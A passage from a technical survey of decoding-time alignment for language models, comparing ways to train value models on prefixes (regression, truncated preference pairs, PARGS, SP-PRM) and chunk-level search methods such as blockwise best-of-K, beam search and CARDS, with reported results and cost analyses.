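| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

More data helped at each step, with no sign of levelling off, but the gains in reward were not proportional to the reductions in error. The first increase in data barely reduced the error but brought the larger gain in reward, as one might expect if squared error partly measures how well the model tells prompts apart.

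Regression on rewards is also fairly easy to run. The base model stays fixed, so the targets do not shift during training as they do in PPO, where the model is updated alongside the value network. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on humor preferences was so unstable that training had to stop early, and attributes the better results of separate value models partly to the simplicity of regression.

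*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* estimates that iterative refinement needs half the training compute of DPO, and that a single round of plain regression needs a sixteenth of DPO's. The estimate covers only training on a batch, and generating the answers takes a lot more compute. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it once takes about 6. An 8-billion-parameter base model therefore needs about 16 billion operations to generate each token, while training a 1-billion-parameter value model on that token for two epochs takes about 12 billion.

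## Training a value model on pairs of truncated answers

Regression on rewards needs a finished reward model and a large supply of scored answers before the value model can start learning. A one-stage route needs neither. It cuts both answers of a preference pair after the same number of tokens, lets each prefix inherit the label of its answer, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the shortened pair. With y_w≤i for the first i tokens of the preferred answer and y_l≤i for the first i tokens of the other, the loss is

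−log σ( V(x, y_w≤i) − V(x, y_l≤i) ).

Rashid and colleagues proposed training a value model on pairs of truncated answers in 2024, in the same paper as their theorem about prefix scores. Suppose someone preferred a 60-token summary to a 50-token one. Cutting both after 20 tokens gives a new pair, in which the opening of the 60-token summary is labeled as better. Cuts at other points give more pairs from the same label. If a cut falls beyond the end of the shorter answer, the pair consists of that complete answer and a truncated version of the longer one.

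Nobody judged the openings, and the preferred summary may have begun badly and recovered. Rashid and colleagues concede that people find fragments hard to compare. They interpret the label as recording which full answer was preferred. Under this interpretation, the label a prefix inherits from the full answer is a noisy observation of the outcome, much like the single final reward that regression uses as the target for every prefix. With enough pairs, this noise mostly pulls the scores of two prefixes closer together.

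### What complete answers leave open

The argument for training on prefixes is based on the theorem that complete answers alone don't determine prefix scores. The theorem is proved by counting equations. A text's score can be treated as a running total, to which each token adds or subtracts something. Preference pairs of complete answers constrain the total at the end of each answer but not the totals before it, so the total at the halfway point can be anything.

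This result is about the training objective. A trained network's scores for partial answers may still be meaningful, because the network applies the same weights to half an answer as to a whole one, and half an answer often looks like a short complete answer. Measurements disagree on how well scoring carries over from whole answers to partial ones. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models from seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At the halfway point, the preferred answer had the higher score in 48% to 60% of pairs, compared with 84% to 94% at the end. *InCo-DPO* (2025), by contrast, reports a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's scores for the first 100 tokens of an answer and for the whole answer.

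The correlation overstates how useful the prefix scores are. Some answers had fewer than 100 tokens, so the prefix and the whole answer were the same text. The sample also covered many prompts, so part of the correlation may only reflect which prompts tend to get high scores. Another part of the gap may come from how each study obtained its scores. Nikulkov used the network's output at a middle token, a position that ordinary training ignores. Scoring a truncated text as if it were complete is closer to a reward model's usual task.

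A small test favours the pessimistic reading. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries, truncated three quarters of the pairs at various points, and asked two people which summary in each looked more promising. An ordinary reward model's scores matched their choices on 80% of the complete pairs but only 43% to 50% of the truncated ones. These figures are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

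In practice, prefix scores still carry some information. In a summarization test in Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper, token-by-token steering with an ordinary reward model raised the average reward from 0.98 to 1.46. The theorem is best read as a warning that such scores are a by-product of generalization, and that their quality varies from one network to another.

### What the trained score means

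For the truncated loss, Rashid and colleagues prove a lemma about what the network learns. Given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, any two prefixes p₁ and p₂ of answers to the same prompt satisfy

σ( V(x, p₁) − V(x, p₂) ) = P( the answer beginning with p₁ is preferred | x, p₁, p₂ ),

where P is the probability in the preference data. If answers that begin with p₁ beat answers that begin with p₂ in 73% of comparisons, the two scores should differ by 1. As with regression on existing answers, the endings are those of the dataset's writers.

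The proof starts from the fact that this kind of loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed one. It then assumes that a flexible network can achieve this for every pair at once. But even a flexible network assigns only one score to each prefix, while the data contain a separate probability for each pair of prefixes.

The prefixes from the earlier example show the problem. Prefix A always ends with a reward of 1, and prefix B ends with 3 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. Add a prefix C that always ends with 0, and suppose that the labels for complete answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. B then beats C with probability 0.3 · σ(3) + 0.7 · σ(0), which is 63.6%. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

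| Comparison | Probability that the first wins | True log-odds | Log-odds from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| B over C | 63.6% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| A over B | 54.8% | 0.19 | 0.27 |

If the scores matched the first two rows, A would lead B by 1.00 − 0.56 = 0.44, but the true figure is 0.19, so no single score per prefix fits all three rows. When the three comparisons are equally common, minimizing the loss gives scores of about 0.91 for A, 0.64 for B and 0 for C, and the gaps between them are slightly off in every row.

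Although the Bradley-Terry model holds for the complete answers here, it fails for the prefixes, because averaging logistic curves over different endings does not give a logistic function of a difference between two scores. More data or a larger network would not fix this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) covers the same issue for preference learning in general and gives the conditions under which preference probabilities can have a Bradley-Terry form.

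*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies preference data in which something unrecorded, such as the judge's identity, affects the labels. It proves that the Bradley-Terry loss then ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of being preferred to the others. For prefixes, the unrecorded factor is the ending, so the loss ranks them by Borda count, and a prefix's rank depends on which prefixes it is compared with. Against a prefix that always ends with a reward of 3, B wins 18% of the time and A only 12%. If the data contain A, B and two such strong prefixes, with all pairs equally common, B's average is higher than A's and their order reverses.

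In the three-way example, the misfit is small. Under the fitted scores, A beats B 56.6% of the time instead of 54.8%. How the model scores risky prefixes matters more. Because the logistic curve flattens out, beating C by 3 points counts for only a little more than beating it by 1, so B's best endings add little to its score. B's score is 70% of A's, whereas its mean value is 90% of A's and its soft value at λ = 1 is nearly twice A's. A value model trained on truncated pairs is therefore even less likely than a regression model to keep a risky but promising prefix.

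Rashid and colleagues themselves criticised the method on similar grounds a year later. In their counterexample, three answers share an opening. One is the best answer in the dataset and beats a rival, while the other two lose to the same rival. The opening wins only one of three comparisons, so its score is lower than the rival's, even though it can lead to the best answer. This objection is decisive only if a prefix should be scored by its best possible completion. A score meant to predict the usual outcome should be lower when two of three endings are poor.

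### Token-by-token steering with PARGS

Rashid and colleagues call their steering method PARGS, for Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling. At each step, it samples from the ten most likely next tokens using the earlier sampling rule, with the trained score V in place of the soft value. They prove that the resulting distribution is proportional to a ratio of two optimal steered distributions, one over prefixes of the new length and one over prefixes one token shorter. The derivation works for any scoring function, so it is not evidence that the steered text is good.

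Rashid and colleagues tested their method, PARGS, on summarization, using a GPT-2 Large model already tuned for the task. They took an existing reward model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, and trained it for one more epoch on pairs of truncated answers. They then generated summaries of 100 Reddit posts and scored them with a separate reward model for complete answers. PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, an earlier method that steers with an ordinary reward model, and 0.32 for Controlled Decoding in its CD-FUDGE form. Choosing the best of ten complete summaries gave 2.2, and fine-tuning with PPO gave 2.41. The standard errors are around 0.2, or 0.33 for Controlled Decoding.

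Part of PARGS's lead over ARGS comes from sampling tokens, whereas ARGS always takes the highest-scoring one. When PARGS also took the highest-scoring token, its average was 2.06, so truncated training accounts for roughly 0.5 of the 0.8 difference. The gain was much smaller on other tests. The table includes the other tests from the same paper and two from a later paper by Rashid and colleagues. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

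| Task and base model | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | ARGS | PARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 0.32 | 1.57 | 2.36 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −1.08 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 1B (2025) | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B (2025) | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.63 |

PARGS comes first in every row, but in the rerun on summaries its lead over ARGS shrank to 0.10, about half a standard error. On dialogue with Llama 2, the difference from ARGS was not significant (p = 0.46), and it disappeared when both methods took the top token. Best-of-ten scored far higher than PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback, with rewards of 0.17 and 1.15. But Rashid and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 2 7B as the base model, best-of-ten adds nine times the base model's own computation, while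 PARGS adds about half of it.

The low figures for Controlled Decoding also call for caution, because they may partly reflect a poor choice of steering strength, λ. In a separate test of PARGS with ten candidate tokens, the average reward rose from −0.02 at λ = 0.5 to 3.88 at λ = 1.5. A steering method can therefore appear ineffective at the wrong strength, and the right strength differs between methods because one value model outputs predicted rewards and the other outputs something like log-odds. The table is reasonable evidence that training on truncated pairs improves an ordinary reward model for token-level steering, but weaker evidence that truncated pairs work better than regression.

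The method doesn't need many truncated pairs. As their number grew from one to one and a half times the number of original pairs, the average reward for summaries rose from 1.64 to 2.32. Using two or three times as many truncated pairs as original pairs made no further difference beyond the noise.

### Filtering truncated pairs with a second reward model

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, use truncated pairs for search by chunks, but they don't trust every inherited label. Their method, SP-PRM, retrains an existing reward model as follows:

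1. For each preference pair, draw a number of cuts at random, five on average, and place them at random positions.
2. Score the two prefixes at each cut with a reference reward model, which stays fixed.
3. Discard the truncated pair if the reference model gives the higher score to the prefix of the losing answer.
4. Give each remaining pair a weight of 1/H, where H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) and p = σ(|score gap|).
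5. Train on the weighted pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

H is the entropy of the reference model's implied preference between the two prefixes, so a confident preference gets a large weight. The weight is 1.4 when the reference model scores the two prefixes equally, 1.7 when the scores differ by 1, 5.2 when they differ by 3, and 25 when they differ by 5. Short prefixes usually have small score differences, so they count for less.

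With the same number of training pairs, cutting answers at random points worked slightly better than cutting them at every token. In chunk-level beam search with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the win-or-tie rate against the unsteered model was 70.3% with random cuts and 68.0% with cuts at every token. Cutting a 100-token answer at every token produces 100 nearly identical examples, so the same number of pairs covers far fewer answers.

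Xie and colleagues justify training on truncated answers with a property they call score consistency. A scorer has this property if, whenever one complete answer scores at least as high as another, its prefix of any given length also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a search guided by such a scorer can find the best answer. But a useful scorer has to violate the property as literally stated, because good and bad answers often share a beginning. Suppose the best and worst answers to a prompt both begin with "The". Every other answer scores between these two, so score consistency requires its first word to get the same score as "The".

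The filter also changes what the value model learns. The reference model always ranks a given pair of prefixes the same way, and the filter keeps only the labels that agree with that ranking. The remaining data therefore no longer show whether the first prefix led to the better answer 55% of the time or 95%. As a result, Rashid and colleagues' lemma is not useful for interpreting the trained score, which mostly reproduces the reference model's ranking, with more weight on comparisons where that ranking tends to be right. The reference model was itself trained on complete answers, so the theorem about undetermined prefix scores applies to it as well. Xie and colleagues rely on evidence that strong reward models do well on prefixes anyway, agreeing with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in more than 65% of cases.

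The results still favour the filter. The search kept 8 prefixes at a time, sampled 8 continuations of each, and used chunks of 30 tokens. Higher is better in the table except in the last two rows, which give the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test and base model | Unsteered | Ordinary reward model | Truncated pairs, no reference model | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, win or tie, Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
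| Dialogue, win or tie, Llama 3 8B | 50% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Grade-school maths, Llama 3.2 1B | 54.0% | 57.5% | | 61.0% |
| Grade-school maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 65.5% | | 68.0% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 42.8% | | 40.1% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B | 48.6% | 35.6% | | 33.2% |

GPT-4 judged the dialogue answers against those of the unsteered model. The percentages are all multiples of one third, so there were probably 300 comparisons, and the rise from 68.0% to 74.3% would be 19 answers. The effect is modest for one test, but its direction is the same in all six rows. Average reward moved much less, from 3.09 to 3.19 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

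On the maths problems, token-by-token steering with the ordinary reward model lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5%. With SP-PRM, accuracy was 52.5%. Better prefix scores thus removed most of the loss, but steering token by token still did not improve accuracy beyond the original 54.0%.

Two problems weaken these results. For dialogue, the reference model had 7 billion parameters and the trained one had 2 billion, so some of the gain may come from copying a larger model's judgments. A fair test would also steer with the larger model directly. The second problem is that SP-PRM's reported gain in word overlap between generated and human summaries is exactly 0.0131 for three different search methods and for both model sizes. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce identical gains, so the paper's other figures also call for some caution.

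### Why plain truncation helped in one study and hurt in the other

Without the reference model, SP-PRM is close to the original method of Rashid and colleagues, but it did worse than an unmodified reward model. Xie and colleagues tested six search methods with two base models, and plain training on truncated answers lowered the dialogue win-or-tie rate in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the problem was not specific to one search method. The answers also became more repetitive. The trained scorer was clearly worse, although the 12 results are not independent because they all used it.

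Chunk size does not explain the difference between the studies. PARGS steers token by token, the setting in which plain truncation hurt most in Xie and colleagues' tests, with a drop from 56.3% to 46.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The difference in task explains much of the disagreement. Rashid and colleagues saw their large gain on summaries, whereas Xie and colleagues report the version without a reference model for dialogue. On dialogue, PARGS had no measurable advantage over ARGS in the 2024 tests and a small one in the 2025 rerun. The remaining conflict is that one study found little or no benefit on dialogue and the other found a moderate loss. A TL;DR summary is a few dozen tokens long and has to get to the point at once, so its opening is probably a good indicator of its quality. Dialogue answers are longer, and Mudgal and colleagues found that even a reward model given the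 complete text often fails to predict their labels.

Another likely cause is that the retrained model lost some of its ability to score complete answers. Best-of-N uses only those scores, so bad prefix scores can't affect it. Yet plain truncated training lowered the best-of-64 result from 71.7% to 67.0% for the smaller base model and from 70.3% to 66.0% for the larger one. This loss also matters in chunk-level beam search, which ends by choosing among several complete answers, but not in PARGS, which never makes such a choice.

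Xie and colleagues also used only a fifth of the dialogue pairs and cut each one about five times, while Rashid and colleagues made about one and a half truncated pairs per original pair. Seeing the same answer with the same label at five different lengths makes it easier for a network to memorize which answers won. Neither group tested this, but using more pairs with fewer cuts and keeping some complete pairs would be simple precautions.

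### When an answer's label suits its beginning

Inherited labels work best when the difference in quality shows early and lasts. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They took 1,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, cut the answers at various lengths, had a language model finish each prefix several times, and scored the results with a reward model. On average, completions scored higher when the prefix came from the preferred answer, even if that prefix was only a few tokens long. The gap grew with prefix length, but more and more slowly.

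An average gap can hide reversals in many individual pairs, so they also tested pairs one by one. They cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one, had a model complete it again, and checked whether the original ranking held. It did in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset and the model. These figures are close to a best case for label inheritance, because the cut removes only the end of one answer. A cut after 20 tokens removes far more, so it must reverse more rankings.

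Xiao and colleagues used the truncated pairs to fine-tune language models, with DPO and a related method called SimPO, and did not train value models. Their results are still the best available guide to how much label noise the approach tolerates. With SimPO on Llama 3 8B, they compared three datasets:

| Rankings that survived the cut | Average reward gap in the dataset (×100) | Change in win rate from truncation |
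|---|---|---|
| 93.8% | 0.6 | −2.8 points |
| 98.5% | 2.3 | +2.0 points |
| 98.9% | 2.9 | +2.9 points |

Truncation hurt when about 6% of the rankings changed and helped when fewer than 2% did. Three datasets are too few to establish a threshold, and the reward gap varies along with the survival rate, so the first dataset may have had less informative labels. In either case, it makes sense to truncate pairs in which one answer is clearly better and leave out the close calls. This may partly explain why SP-PRM's filter helped, since it favours pairs with a large gap in the reference model's scores.

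The largest gain was in safety. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, truncation raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 45.2% with ordinary DPO to 82.1%. A refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the first few words, so the label fits even a very short prefix. Xiao and colleagues warn that truncation may fail where the decisive token comes at the end, as with the final answer to a mathematics problem. A wrong solution may contain nine correct steps before its one mistake, and the label inherited from the full answer then marks all nine as part of the worse answer. Over many pairs these errors partly cancel, because correct steps also occur in winning solutions, but this takes much more data.

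Their tests also support cutting both answers to the same length. With DPO on the Mistral model, the win rate was 12.9% with complete answers, 17.2% with the first half of each answer, and 24.9% with both answers cut to half the length of the shorter one. Proportional cuts leave the longer answer longer, so the network can still use length as a clue to the label. The same concern applies to PARGS and SP-PRM, which both allow cuts beyond the end of the shorter answer. A value model trained on such pairs can learn that stopping early is good or bad in general, so placing all cuts before the shorter answer ends would be safer.

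Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that the first half of an answer often contains nearly all the information a reward model uses. They trained reward models on shortened answers and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between complete answers. With one training dataset, accuracy was 75.9% for models trained on complete answers, 76.4% for the first 40% of each answer, and 69.9% for the first quarter. With another, it was 66.0% for complete answers, 72.2% for the first half, and 62.4% for the first third.

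This supports label inheritance down to about 40% of an answer, but it can also mean that the labels reflect superficial features. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated answers may improve test scores while moving the model further from what people want. The first tokens of an answer can show its format and tone, and sometimes which model wrote it, long before there is enough text to judge whether its content is right. A value model that relies on such features would rank openings by style and be of little use later in the search, when all the candidates continue the same prefix in the same style.

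### Deriving prefix scores from the final score

A less drastic option still compares complete answers but also trains the prefix scores to move toward the complete answer's score. Nikulkov trains one network with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on complete pairs and adds two penalties for every answer. These are the squared differences between each prefix's score and, respectively, the complete answer's score and the score one token later. Training treats the later score in each penalty as a fixed target, so the prefix scores move toward the final score and not the other way round.

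These penalties use the same regression targets as the two-stage route, the final reward and the next prediction, but one network supplies both the predictions and the reward. The best score for a prefix is again an average of the final scores of the answers that begin with it. This average always exists as a single number, so the conflict between A, B and C does not arise. The method also preserves the difference between a narrow loss and a heavy one, which inherited labels lose. If an answer loses narrowly, its final score is only slightly lower than the winner's, and so are the targets for its prefixes.

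With Llama 3.1 8B, the penalties raised accuracy at the halfway point from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete answers barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%. The penalties have to be light, however. In a separate test with only the first penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy on complete answers from 92.7% to 72.8%.

*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a related method to spread the label of a complete answer, based on the probability that a language model assigns to each continuation. The definition of mean value implies that the values before and after an almost certain chunk are almost the same, so the two scores should be close. The scores may differ a lot when the chunk is unlikely. Nikulkov's second penalty instead discourages every jump in score equally, including the jump at a token where the answer goes wrong.

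Nikulkov tested the resulting models as critics in PPO and as detectors of errors in mathematical solutions, but not for choosing between chunks. For someone who has preference pairs but lacks the resources to sample and score new answers, Nikulkov's method still looks like a safer starting point than plain truncation, because it preserves the model's ability to score complete answers, which Xie and colleagues' unfiltered version damaged. One weakness is that its prefix scores, like inherited labels, depend on the dataset's writers and not on the base model.

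## Using the scores to choose between chunks

The simplest search with a trained value model is blockwise best-of-K, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced. It starts from an empty prefix:

1. Sample K chunks of L tokens from the base model, each continuing the current prefix.
2. Score the K longer prefixes with the value model.
3. Keep the one with the highest score and discard the rest.
4. Stop if the kept text ends with the end-of-text marker. Otherwise return to step 1.

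Sometimes the base model writes the end-of-text marker partway through a chunk. That candidate is then a complete answer, but the search still compares it with the unfinished ones by score alone. The search ends if it picks the complete answer and otherwise discards that answer permanently. The length of the answer therefore depends on how the value model scores finished text relative to unfinished text. If the value model rates unfinished text slightly too high, the search will pass over good places to stop.

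Chunk-level beam search keeps W prefixes alive instead of one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, give the following procedure:

1. Start with W copies of the empty prefix.
2. For each unfinished prefix, sample K chunks of L tokens from the base model. A finished answer gets an empty chunk, so it stays among the candidates unchanged.
3. Score all the candidates (W × K of them while nothing has finished) and keep the W with the highest scores.
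4. Repeat from step 2 until all W are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

Setting W = 1 gives blockwise best-of-K. If the chunk is also long enough to hold a whole answer, the procedure becomes best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues ranked candidates by implicit value scores, while Liu and colleagues ran the same search with a trained value model.

Finished answers can cause two problems. If a program stored K copies of a finished answer, those copies could fill every place and end the search early. The algorithm avoids this by treating the candidates as a set, so a finished answer counts once. A finished answer can also lose its place to unfinished prefixes whose forecasts are too high. Suppose it scores 2, and W prefixes are forecast to score 2.1 but end up scoring 1.5. The search then discards the answer that scores 2 and returns one that scores 1.5. Storing finished answers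 separately and comparing them all at the end would avoid this second problem without generating any more text.

The W prefixes are also not fully independent, because several can continue the same earlier prefix. With W = 2 and K = 2, if the scores were random, both survivors of a round would continue the same prefix a third of the time, and the final two answers would differ, on average, only in their last three chunks. Useful scores increase the overlap, because continuations of the better prefix tend to score higher.

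### What the search costs

With W = 2, K = 2 and L = 30, the setting Liu and colleagues used for chat models, the search takes ten rounds to produce a 300-token answer and samples four chunks in each round. Best-of-4 generates the same amount of text, which is why Zhou and colleagues always compare the search with best-of-N at N = W × K.

| | Chunk-level beam search | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of selection | 10 | 1 |
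| Pieces of text sampled | 40 chunks | 4 answers |
| Tokens generated | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Scorer calls | 40 | 4 |
| Answer tokens the scorer reads, with a cache | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Answer tokens the scorer reads, without a cache | 6,600 | 1,200 |

The last two rows show how much the computation depends on the implementation. A cache stores a network's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so each call processes only the 30 new tokens. Without a cache, the scorer reprocesses the prompt and the whole prefix on every call. With a cache and a value model much smaller than the base model, the 40 calls add little computation. Steering token by token with the same kind of scorer would need at least one call per token.

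Blockwise best-of-K can also show text sooner than best-of-N, which has to finish all its answers first. Each kept chunk is final, so a user can start reading after 30 tokens. A wider beam loses some of this advantage because only the text that all W prefixes share is certain to appear in the answer.

Long chunks make sense when no cache is available. Zhou and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 through an interface that kept no cache between calls, so they paid to process the context again for every new chunk. They used chunks of 100 tokens there, instead of 30.

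### How strongly the search selects

KL divergence from the base model shows how hard a search selects. Rank all the chunks that the base model might write after a prefix by their scores, and let u be a chunk's position in that ranking, so that u = 0.9 means it beats 90% of what the base model would write. A single random chunk is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of K has the probability density K·u^(K−1), because the other K − 1 candidates must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density for the chosen chunk:

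log K + (K − 1) · E[log u] = log K − (K − 1)/K,

since log u averages −1/K for the best of K. The result is exact if no two chunks have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. Mudgal and colleagues multiply it by the number of chunks to get a bound for the whole answer.

For K = 4, the bound is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 per chunk, or about 6.4 for ten chunks. Best-of-4 on complete answers makes one such choice, so its bound is 0.636 in total. Best-of-N needs about 1,575 complete answers to reach a bound of 6.4 and so select about as strongly as the ten chunk choices. That would mean generating some 470,000 tokens instead of 1,200.

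The bound depends only on K and the number of chunks, so it is the same however accurate the scorer is. The gain in reward depends on how accurate the scores are and which chunks determine the reward. Suppose the value model is perfect and the rewards of the base model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If ten chunks contribute equally and independently to the reward, blockwise best-of-4 raises it by 3.3 on average, compared with 3.4 for best-of-1,575 on whole answers and 1.0 for best-of-4 on whole answers. But if the first chunk alone determines the reward, blockwise best-of-4 also gains only 1.0, and the other nine choices move the text away from the base model without increasing the reward.

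Drift also limits how large K can usefully be. Over an answer of ten chunks, drift reaches 9.6 with K = 6 and 12.0 with K = 8, and Mudgal and colleagues stopped their comparisons at 10. Wider beams need a different calculation because they select less strongly for the same number of tokens. With W = 2 and K = 2, for example, the search keeps two of four candidates in each round instead of one.

### Results from Controlled Decoding

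Blockwise selection did best in Mudgal and colleagues' test with answer length as the reward. With K = 6 and a value model trained by CD-Q, it matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence while generating about an eighth as much text. The KL formula gives 2.93 for best-of-50 and 0.96 for one choice among six, so matching the KL divergence implies about three chunks per answer. Length is an easy target for this kind of search, which largely involves rejecting candidates that stop too soon. They also compared blockwise selection on the untuned model with best-of-K on a DPO-tuned model, using K = 4, 8 and 16 for both. Blockwise selection gave longer answers at the same KL divergence, and its lead grew with K.

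With learned rewards, the results were more modest. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection substantially raised the win rate against the base model, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, while token-by-token steering did little better than the other methods. On summaries, blockwise selection beat IPO, a fine-tuning method related to DPO. But at the same KL divergence, best-of-K on complete answers did better than blockwise selection on both tasks.

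One reason is that best-of-K ranked answers with the reward model itself, while blockwise selection used the value models. Even on complete answers, the value models agreed with the human label on only 63% of test pairs, against the reward model's 71%. The comparison also doesn't account for computation, and best-of-K needs many more samples to reach a given KL divergence. The result shows that blockwise selection gains less than best-of-K at the same KL divergence, but not which method is better for the same amount of computation.

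Blockwise selection can use fewer candidates if the model is fine-tuned first. At a KL divergence of about 5, a DPO-tuned model with K = 8 did about as well as the untuned model with K = 32. These figures fit the formula if an answer has about two chunks. The published tests therefore involved only two or three choices per answer, and they provide little evidence of how well the scores work over ten choices.

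Larger chunks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues tested sizes only up to 32 tokens because longer chunks would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-K. The finding makes sense because a few more tokens rarely change the predicted score much, while every additional choice adds to the KL divergence. For a 320-token answer with K = 4, the upper bound on KL divergence is 6.4 with 32-token chunks and 25 with 8-token chunks. The paper plots this bound, which overstates the disadvantage of short chunks because short candidates are often identical, making the actual divergence lower.

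The length penalty added during generation was a second score. It kept answers from growing longer, as they did under selection for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, but it reduced the gain in win rate. Adding scores this way is mathematically sound for mean values, because the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values. Two exact value models therefore combine into an exact value model for the new reward. Soft values do not add this way, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials cannot be split into a separate term for each reward.

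### Beam width and chunk length

A fairer test of chunk selection gives both methods the same scorer and the same number of generated tokens. Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent, with scores from a tuned and an untuned 7-billion-parameter model.

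| Base model | N for best-of-N | Unsteered | Best-of-N | Chunk-level beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 |

The differences between the last two columns are small for a test of 805 prompts, but the search did better in all five comparisons. With a different pair of scoring models, it again did better for every base model, by 1.2 to 3.5 points. GPT-3.5 had some of the smallest gains in both tests, as expected with 100-token chunks, which leave only a few choices per answer.

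The best way to split a fixed number of chunks between W and K depends on the task. With GPT-2 models and 16 chunks per round, Zhou and colleagues got the most positive film reviews from W = 1 and K = 16, and the best summaries from W = 8 and K = 2. Short chunks suited the reviews, while medium-length chunks worked best for summaries. Every sentence in a positive review can add to the reward, so the text with the highest score so far is usually worth continuing. The opening of a summary is a less reliable guide to the final reward, so keeping several alternatives can help the search recover from an early mistake. These tests used implicit value scores, and the best settings for a trained value model may differ.

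### Other ways to cut and accept chunks

The simplest approach is to cut the text at a fixed length and keep the chunk with the top score, but there are others. CARDS, from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), ends a chunk where the base model becomes uncertain and accepts or rejects each chunk individually. AdaSearch, from *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025), samples more candidates early in the answer. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) chooses at random, with better-scoring text more likely to be kept. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) changes the text only when the predicted outcome is bad.

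The methods also use different scorers. Some use a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution.

| Method | Where it cuts | What it keeps | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise best-of-K | Fixed length | Best of K | Trained value model |
| Chunk-level beam search | Fixed length | Best W of W × K | Implicit value score or trained value model |
| CARDS | Where the next token is uncertain | First candidate to pass a random test | Ordinary reward model |
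| AdaSearch | Fixed length | Best of K, with K shrinking | Ordinary reward model, sentiment classifier or process reward model |
| Blockwise sequential Monte Carlo | Fixed length | Random draw weighted by reward | Process reward model or unit tests |
| Value-filtered decoding | After every token | First candidate above a threshold | Trained value model |

CARDS ends a chunk when the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution, −Σ p·log p, exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which tends to be low within a phrase and higher at the start of the next one. A length limit, for example 32 tokens, prevents very long chunks. Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model is accurate enough at these natural breaks to make a separate value model unnecessary.

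CARDS decides on one chunk at a time. It always accepts a chunk if the prefix including that chunk has a reward at or above a target. If the reward falls short by d, it accepts the chunk with probability exp(−d/β), which is 37% for a shortfall of β and 5% for a shortfall of 3β. After a rejection, it samples another chunk from the same place. The target rises steadily through the answer because longer prefixes tend to have higher rewards. Unlike best-of-K, this rule samples fewer candidates for easy chunks than for difficult ones.

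With a 7-billion-parameter Llama and answers of up to 128 tokens, the average costs per answer and the total times for 100 answers were:

| Method | Base-model passes | Reward-model passes | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS, token by token | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| TreeBoN, a tree search with fixed-length chunks | 856 | 45 | 96 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

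CARDS generated about a third as much text as best-of-20, and GPT-4 gave CARDS's answers a higher average score (6.28 against 5.80). Its chunks averaged 21 tokens. The advantage over TreeBoN was much smaller, so most of the reduction in generated text comes from working in chunks rather than from where CARDS splits the text.

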